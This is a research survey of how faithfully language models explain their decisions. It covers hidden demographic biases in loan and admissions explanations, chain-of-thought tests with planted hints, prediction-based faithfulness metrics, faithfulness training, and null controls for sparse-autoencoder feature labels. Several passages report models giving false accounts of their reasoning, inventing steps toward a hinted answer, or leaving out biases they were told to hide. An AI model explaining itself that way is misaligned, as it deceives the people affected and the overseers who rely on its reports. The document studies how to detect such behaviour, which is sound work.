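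Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in university admissions, largely because it mentioned demographic details so often. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its original explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In some loan decisions, Grok noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant. The search counts this as a mention, so it may drop the attribute. If the background did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant would be worse than leaving it out, because the explanation would contain a false statement. An auditor should therefore count denials separately from acknowledgements.

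Reasoning training did not clearly reduce omissions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training, on loan decisions. The check for mentions removed almost the same share of attributes for both (97.0% and 97.2%), and the two models had the same number of unmentioned biases. Chua and Evans found that reasoning training helped with planted hints, but this benefit may not extend to subtler influences.

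To test whether the search works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular attributes. In half of the 80 cases, they also told it to keep this out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 biases that Gemma wasn't told to hide. This is good evidence that the search can detect a bias once it tests the right attribute. The experiment is less informative about how many biases the search never tests for because the language model doesn't propose them.

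The check for mentions was fairly reliable, agreeing with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. In most of its errors, it found a mention that the annotators did not accept, so it is more likely to miss a real bias than to flag a false one. Repeating the loan test five times with Gemma 3 12B gave similar but not identical results, with gender appearing in all five runs and good English in four.

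### Explanations that differ between social groups

One group may get worse explanations than another even when both receive the same decisions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied language models that explain another system's decisions. They trained classifiers on data about credit, employment, school performance and law students, and sampled 100 people per dataset who had an unfavourable prediction. Five language models received each person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, then wrote an explanation for that person.

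The researchers checked the text against the SHAP values. These values can themselves be misleading, as the loan examples showed, so the check tests only whether the language model reported them correctly.

| Language model | Correct facts about the person | Correct direction of influence | Correct ranking of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
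| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The most common error was what Van den Bulck and colleagues call a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In most of these cases, the language model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with 3% of helpful factors, and the smaller models did it with 51 to 59%.

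In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always helped employees, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience suggests stability. This error affected women more, because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. The model's explanations were right about whether the most important factor helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

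Van den Bulck and colleagues separated the effect of a group label from the effect of a person's other details by changing only the label. The same errors affected younger employees more than older ones, but labelling younger employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their explanations (from 34% to 32%). The model therefore applied the same assumption to everyone, and that assumption was wrong more often for some groups.

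In other cases, the race label itself changed the explanation. In 38% of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that gender and race had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell from 38% to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important factors when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it wasn't.

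Hiding group labels removed most differences of this second kind but not the plausible falsehoods. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups when the labels were hidden. But with only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much broader disparities, but on weaker evidence. Five models explained decisions about pairs of people who differed only in a demographic cue such as a name. The decision was part of the prompt, so only the explanation could vary. Veldanda measured eight properties of the explanations, including length, tone and reading difficulty, and found highly significant disparities in all eight.

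The main test used the absolute difference between the two explanations in each pair, which can never be negative. Almost any two texts differ in length, so the average difference would be above zero even if the models treated every group alike. A null control, such as a comparison of two names from the same group, would show how much difference to expect without bias.

Veldanda also reports the direction of some differences, which avoids this problem. Women received explanations that were on average 17.3 words longer than men's, and Muslims received about 1.6 fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Only 4 of the 25 such comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The result for Muslims had a p-value of 0.032, which would not survive a Bonferroni correction for 25 comparisons.

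### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They say a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. It can leave out minor details of the computation, but not a hint that changed the answer. They are also concerned that researchers treat chains of thought as accounts of the model's real reasoning. In an automated classification of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on the technique, 21.7% did so. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

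Zaman and Srivastava reply that the planted-cue test doesn't distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one. A network does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. The steps it includes may still be ones the network actually took.

They support this with three kinds of experiment on explanations that did not mention the hint. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer often stayed the same, but in many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. In the cases where the answer changed, the written reasoning did affect it.

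The second experiment took many samples of the reasoning for each question. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would produce almost the same result:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

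An applicant normally receives one explanation, so the 13% would matter more to them than the 89%. Repeated sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can ask for 16 explanations and read them all. But repeated sampling didn't help much when the small models received the hint through metadata or black squares, because they almost never mentioned the hint.

The third experiment separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote for each:

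direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives the reasoning it wrote under the hint, but not the hint itself. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3, and the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on every question set.

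This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer and wasn't just added after the model had settled on one. But it doesn't show that a reader could learn about the hint from the reasoning, because a biased argument for the hinted answer would also raise that answer's probability. Likewise, the comma in the beer-review example determined the prediction but was no use to a reader.

The reply also doesn't cover false explanations. Barez and colleagues describe research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, Lindsey and colleagues found some features that calculated the sum and others that worked like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that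 the answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 and invented intermediate results that led to it.

The two sides partly agree. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Both recommend checking the chain of thought against other evidence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the disputed properties as separate requirements. The reasoning should be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it, and complete in the information it takes from the prompt. Reasoning can meet one requirement and fail another, so a single test can't show whether it is faithful.

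How much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone monitoring an AI agent for sabotage may need only one revealing sentence. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that monitors worked better when they could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing. A lender's refusal notice must meet a stricter standard, because it may not leave out a principal reason. If an applicant's religion changed the decision, a notice that mentions only their debt fails this standard, even if the model also considered the debt.

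## Predicting a model's next answer from its own explanation

An explanation that leaves out the deciding factor also misleads readers about what the model will do in the next case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people and that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice, citing a principle of not taking active measures to harm others.

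The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting four women in the car and four men on the crossing. Anyone who believed either explanation would expect the car to continue again, but both models chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which suggests that the models were sparing the women, although one pair of questions isn't enough to prove it.

### A test based on prediction

Mayne and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

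1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, which is a similar question with a few details changed.
3. A second model, the predictor, receives the original question, the answer and the new question. It predicts the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

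Repeating this over many questions gives the predictor's accuracy A under each condition. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78 with explanations. Without them, 30 of every 100 predictions were wrong, and explanations reduced this by 8, so NSG is 0.08/0.30 ≈ 27%. A score of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means the predictor did better without them. The same 8-point rise from 0.90 to 0.98 would give an NSG of 80%, so the measure is unstable when predictions are already good. With a starting accuracy of 0.98, one more correct prediction in 100 would add 50 percentage points to NSG.

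*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation accompanies, so the explanation may reveal it. This is less likely in counterfactual simulation, because the model wrote its explanation for a different question.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in January 2026, including the leading ones of the time. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might leave their jobs, and the seventh contained self-driving car dilemmas. For the six datasets of records, both questions in a pair came from the data and differed in at most two features, such as age group and type of chest pain. The researchers used five language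 models as predictors and averaged their results.

Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows some of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
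|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more useful than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

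Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always chose each model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Explanations written by other models

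A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had only recently joined, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the new question, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

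Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models' explanations are unlikely to come from introspection, because the models have no access to the process that produces their answers. The advantage of self-explanations shows that they contain something specific to the model. Access to a separate reasoning trace can't fully explain this advantage, since it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce one. But a model could have the advantage without observing its own computation. For example, a model that associates recent hiring with leaving will tend to use recent hiring in its answers and mention it in its explanations.

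The advantage of self-explanations over outside ones is also small compared with the total benefit. In the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. Across the five families, the NSG with outside explanations was 88 to 95% of the NSG with self-explanations. A high NSG is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps with prediction, but much weaker evidence that the model has reported on its own reasoning.

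Predicting a model's answer is a lower standard than faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but an observer who followed that account would still have reached the right sum.

### What the average hides

NSG measures only the net effect of explanations on predictions, so explanations that correct 12 of 100 predictions and spoil 4 get the same score as explanations that correct 8 and spoil none. GPT-5.2 has one of the higher scores, yet about one in 13 of its explanations was highly misleading. That rate may include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, because the definition of "highly misleading" doesn't require them to have been right without the explanation.

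An average over datasets can also hide a failure on one of them. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the car dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse on balance. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to hide their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that have one.

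To find out where explanations mislead, they calculated a relative risk for each feature:

RR = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

For breast cancer, whether the patient had received radiation therapy had the highest relative risk, at 1.83. For income, education had the highest (the paper gives both 1.4 and 1.6), followed by occupation at about 1.3. Race, sex and age were all close to 1. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of these failures reflect models struggling to describe how task-relevant factors matter, rather than trying to hide social bias.

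A relative risk of 1 means that changing race was no riskier than leaving it alone. The explanations could still be unreliable about race. In one income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It reversed its prediction when her race was changed to Black and her marital status to divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither. Because both details changed, we can't tell which one mattered.

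The test can't yet assess an explanation that expresses uncertainty. In response to another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. To check this, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

### Why tests that look for errors may stop working

Mayne and colleagues developed NSG because they expect planted-cue tests to become uninformative as models improve and ignore more of the hints. A model that ignored every hint would produce no switched answers to examine, whether or not its explanations were faithful. Tests that look for reasoning errors face the same difficulty, since better models make fewer errors. The researchers call this the vanishing signal problem.

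NSG can be measured even when the model makes no mistakes. An excellent diagnostic model should still change its answer when the symptoms change enough, and a tester can check whether its explanation made that change predictable.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

The result depends heavily on which counterfactuals the tester chooses. If they differ too much from the original question, the predictor needs information that the explanation could not be expected to cover. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for the bill. In a test with Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ.

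Changing one feature at a time keeps the questions similar but can't test how factors combine, and it may create impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method on the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Using real records avoids such cases and partly addresses Herrewijnen and colleagues' concern that models may exploit hidden patterns in synthetic inputs.

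NSG also varies by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, compared with about 35% for each in the main test. An NSG figure describes a model on a particular set of questions, so a hospital or lender would need to measure NSG on its own cases.

### What the predictor can guess by itself

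A predictor may do well by solving the task instead of using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how a classifier would label a text. In one condition, the predictors received only the task description, the possible labels and the text. The classifier had been wrong about half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 0.7. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors:

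0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Explanations did little to help predict the model's answers, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the label "dentist" with words such as "teeth", while another gave academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class_1" prevents predictors from relying on what the labels mean. But the explanation that scored best then only gave the label each name stood for. Like the comma in a beer review, it helped the predictor without describing how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control in every test of this kind.

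Telling the predictor to imitate the model may not help. Mayne and colleagues give this instruction, as does *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which adopted NSG as a measure. When Poché and colleagues added a similar instruction, scores generally fell.

NSG subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without an explanation, which removes much of the effect of their prior knowledge but not of their biases. All five predictors predicted too many changes in the models' answers. When a model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues regard this drop as a benefit of explanations. But any text that argues for the original answer might make a predictor less likely to expect a change, which could be one reason other models' explanations worked almost as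 well. A generic argument for the same answer would be a useful null control.

Stronger predictors also benefited less from explanations. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen3-32B, an NSG of 34%, and from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, an NSG of 23% on a smaller sample. NSG could therefore become somewhat less informative as predictors improve.

### An earlier benchmark that found no benefit

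Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, had reached a much more negative result. Their yes-or-no questions covered 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring, and had no objectively correct answers, so a predictor could not succeed just by knowing the subject. GPT-4 predicted how likely two small models were to answer "yes". For each prediction, it received ten similar questions and that model's answers, with or without explanations.

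The researchers measured the gap between predicted and actual probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. For one model, the average was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without them and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. None of the four kinds of explanation, including the models' own reasons, reliably improved the predictions.

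GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that followed a simple formula. When they gave GPT-4 a rough description of the formula, the gap between its predictions and the model's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Ten human predictors also got no clear overall benefit from explanations of the real model in the study.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. *ALMANACS* tested older, weaker models on questions chosen because the models' behaviour was hard to predict. Its predictor also had to generalise from ten explained answers, while Mayne and colleagues asked about a close variant of a single case.

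### Checking the claims in an explanation

NSG scores a collection of explanations but doesn't identify which statements are false. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) propose FAX, a method that checks individual claims before a user reads them. In their main experiment, a language model explained the actions of other networks rather than its own. Those networks had learned to play Crafter, a survival game.

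FAX splits a draft explanation into claims and, for each uncertain claim, looks for an edited situation in which the claim predicts a particular action. Suppose one claim is that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, the final explanation omits the claim or presents it as uncertain.

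To score an explanation, another language model derives five predictions from it, each consisting of an edited situation and an expected action. A prediction is correct if the player takes the expected action in the edited situation. Over 41 scenarios, FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running these tests gave 0.18. Explanations from a language model without any tools scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness.

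With this score, unlike NSG, each explanation determines its own tests, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may get easier tests. FAX probably also has an advantage because it checks its drafts with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses. Kim and colleagues warn that with familiar datasets about patients or incomes, knowledge of the task can be mistaken for knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues used several such datasets, and Gemini 3 Pro occasionally recognised the diabetes data.

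### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers can also train models to give explanations that score better at predicting their behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with planted hints in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A predictor reads the model's reasoning on a question with a hint and predicts its answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence. Training then makes rewrites that lead to correct predictions more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

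One question was whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving, and the user suggested that she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it still agreed, but wrote that it would normally say she was wrong and was adjusting its answer to match the user's view.

On one dataset, the predictor went from detecting 12% of hint-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The hints used in training changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to a set of general knowledge questions, so planted cues still had a measurable effect on this model.

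The improvement was narrow. When the new questions were general variations instead of hints, predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

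In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or hint if and only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks not used in training. Training models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer did not make them mention it in their explanations.

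Training transferred little between inserted words and hints, and explanations became shorter. Cheah and colleagues also determined only once, before training, which insertions were influential. The models' answers may have changed during training, so some rewards may have been for describing an earlier version of the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance, because it found that a model trained to explain itself could describe its current behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to describe.

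In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a model to imitate flips of named coins with different biases, then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. For ten coins left out of this second stage, the fit between stated and actual bias (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other coins did about equally well.

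In a second experiment, a model described its rules for handling sensitive requests. The same model provided the training reward by acting as a jury with several ethical outlooks, so a separate auditor model gives better evidence of success. Using the stated rules, the auditor correctly predicted refusals 36% of the time before training and 92% afterwards.

Pres and colleagues also trained in the opposite direction, changing the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse substantially more harmless requests. This training makes an explanation accurate by changing the behaviour it describes, which is an improvement only if the stated rule is good.

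## Feature labels that score well on an untrained network

Researchers test a label for a feature inside a network by using the label to predict which texts will activate the feature, much as an observer can test a model's self-explanation by using it to predict the model's next answer. Feature labels can score well even when the network has never been trained.

### From activations to labelled features

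To split an activation x into features, a sparse autoencoder treats it as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. An encoder estimates the strengths z, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function f sets most of the strengths to zero. In a common version called TopK, it keeps only the k largest. The standard training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the strengths:

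loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders that split each activation of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features, with as few as 80 active at a time. The loss does not depend on whether a feature means anything to a person.

To label a feature, software runs a large collection of text through the network and finds the passages that activate the feature most. A language model reads these passages, with the activating words marked, and writes a short label. In an example from EleutherAI, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the label might be "idioms". EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

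### How the comparison texts affect the score

A language model acts as a judge to score each label. In detection, the judge receives the label and some new texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the judge predicts whether those are the words that activated the feature.

In the earlier example, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word stop". The test uses 10 texts that activate the feature and 10 that don't, and the judge applies the label perfectly. If none of the inactive texts contains "stop", the label scores 20/20. If four of them do, the judge wrongly predicts activity on those four, and the label scores 16/20.

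If five of the ten active texts contain "won't stop", the label "stop after don't" misses those five and scores 15/20. The choice of inactive texts doesn't affect this score, because none of them can contain "don't stop".

| Inactive texts containing "stop" | Score of "the word stop" | Score of "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20/20 | 15/20 |
| 4 | 16/20 | 15/20 |
| 6 | 14/20 | 15/20 |
| 10 | 10/20 | 15/20 |

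The choice of comparison texts therefore determines which label looks better, and random texts favour the broad one. If one text in 200 contains "stop", the chance that ten random texts all lack it is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%.

EleutherAI acknowledges that random texts are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and suggests using texts that activate similar features instead. It also reversed the test by asking a language model to write sentences that fit a label. For a significant fraction of labels, these sentences didn't activate the feature, though this may be partly due to the model that wrote them.

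### Earlier null controls

Harder comparison texts make the test stricter, but a null control is needed to show what score to expect when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

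In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained image model's heatmaps with those from two null controls, the same network with random weights and a model trained on shuffled labels. Heatmaps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which later gave similar heatmaps for faulty and sound bone-age models, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights did. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original.

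*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much failing a sanity check proves, because the result depends on the images. It tested guided backpropagation on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the correct answer. The method passed because it highlighted the right object in trained models and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random model. When an image contains only one object, a heatmap may highlight that object regardless of what the model has learned, because there is little else to highlight.

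### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null control on feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- The trained model.
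- A model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words at the input.
- The original model before any training.
- A control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

Heap and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they examined and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

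The trained and random models' scores were much closer to each other than to the control's. The autoencoders also rebuilt the two models' activations with broadly similar accuracy. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't remove the similarity.

For the largest model, Heap and colleagues published two randomly chosen features from each layer they examined. The ten features from layers 0 to 16 score an average of 0.92 in the trained model, 0.83 in the random model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 in the control. Ten features are too few to measure the gap between the trained and random models precisely, but they show that a random model can have many features with high-scoring labels.

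Some of these high-scoring labels are wrong. In the random model, one feature responded to the ending of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted", but its label was about the fragment "ol". The label still scored 0.926, perhaps because it also mentioned suffixes. Another feature responded to "times", but its label was about "rise" and "lock" and scored 0.910.

One label in the trained model was too broad, like the label "the word stop". The feature's strongest examples included house numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German addresses, but its label described numbers used as identifiers or counters in formal documents, academic papers and technical texts. The label scored 0.957. Fuzzing creates the wrongly marked texts by marking random words, few of which are numbers, so the judge could do well even though the label didn't mention addresses.

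The score also did not distinguish a poor autoencoder from a standard one. For the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder with far fewer features than the standard one and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its labels scored about the same.

### Why random networks have readable features

The control used the trained weights, but its labels scored no better than guessing because each word got a different embedding every time it appeared. In the random models, each word always had the same embedding. Good scores therefore depended on consistent embeddings and didn't require learned weights.

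Heap and colleagues suggest two ways that readable features could arise without training. In the first, the input already has a sparse structure, and the network preserves it. Suppose that an input x combines a few active features z through a matrix D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives:

Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, from D to WD. An autoencoder could therefore still find them.

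The second explanation is that the random network creates some of the sparse structure itself. When Heap and colleagues passed random numbers without sparse structure through a small random network, autoencoders could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as those from structured inputs. The researchers did not determine which explanation matters more for language models.

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers pointed out that features responding to a single word are the easiest to label, and that random networks have many of them. They also quoted a 2023 Anthropic control experiment on a small model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-word features, for words such as "span", "file" and "nature", but could not make much sense of the others. It concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution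 of words alone. People who read the features could therefore see a difference between trained and random networks that average label scores may hide.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

Heap and colleagues tried to measure this difference with entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread over more words:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word t, counted over its strongest examples. If all the activity is on one word, the entropy is 0. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features there are more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models. The table shows some of the published features from layer 16 of the largest model.

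| Version | Label, shortened | Entropy | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with trained embeddings | The word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | Words about death and mourning | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Control | Function words, punctuation and brand names | 0.583 | 0.472 |

High entropy alone doesn't indicate learning, because the control's features were active on many unrelated words. The trained model stood out because it had features with both high entropy and high label scores, which means they responded to many different words that a single label could describe.

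Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and it can underestimate a feature that depends on context. For example, a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0 because it is active on only one word, but a network has to combine two words to produce it.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each achieved an explained variance of about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak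 evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction).
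- The Frozen Encoder keeps the random weights that determine which activations each feature responds to. It can still learn how strong the response must be to count, as well as the feature directions.

The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B. The concept test measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, from a single feature. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. The editing test swaps features between words to change one fact without changing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

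| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
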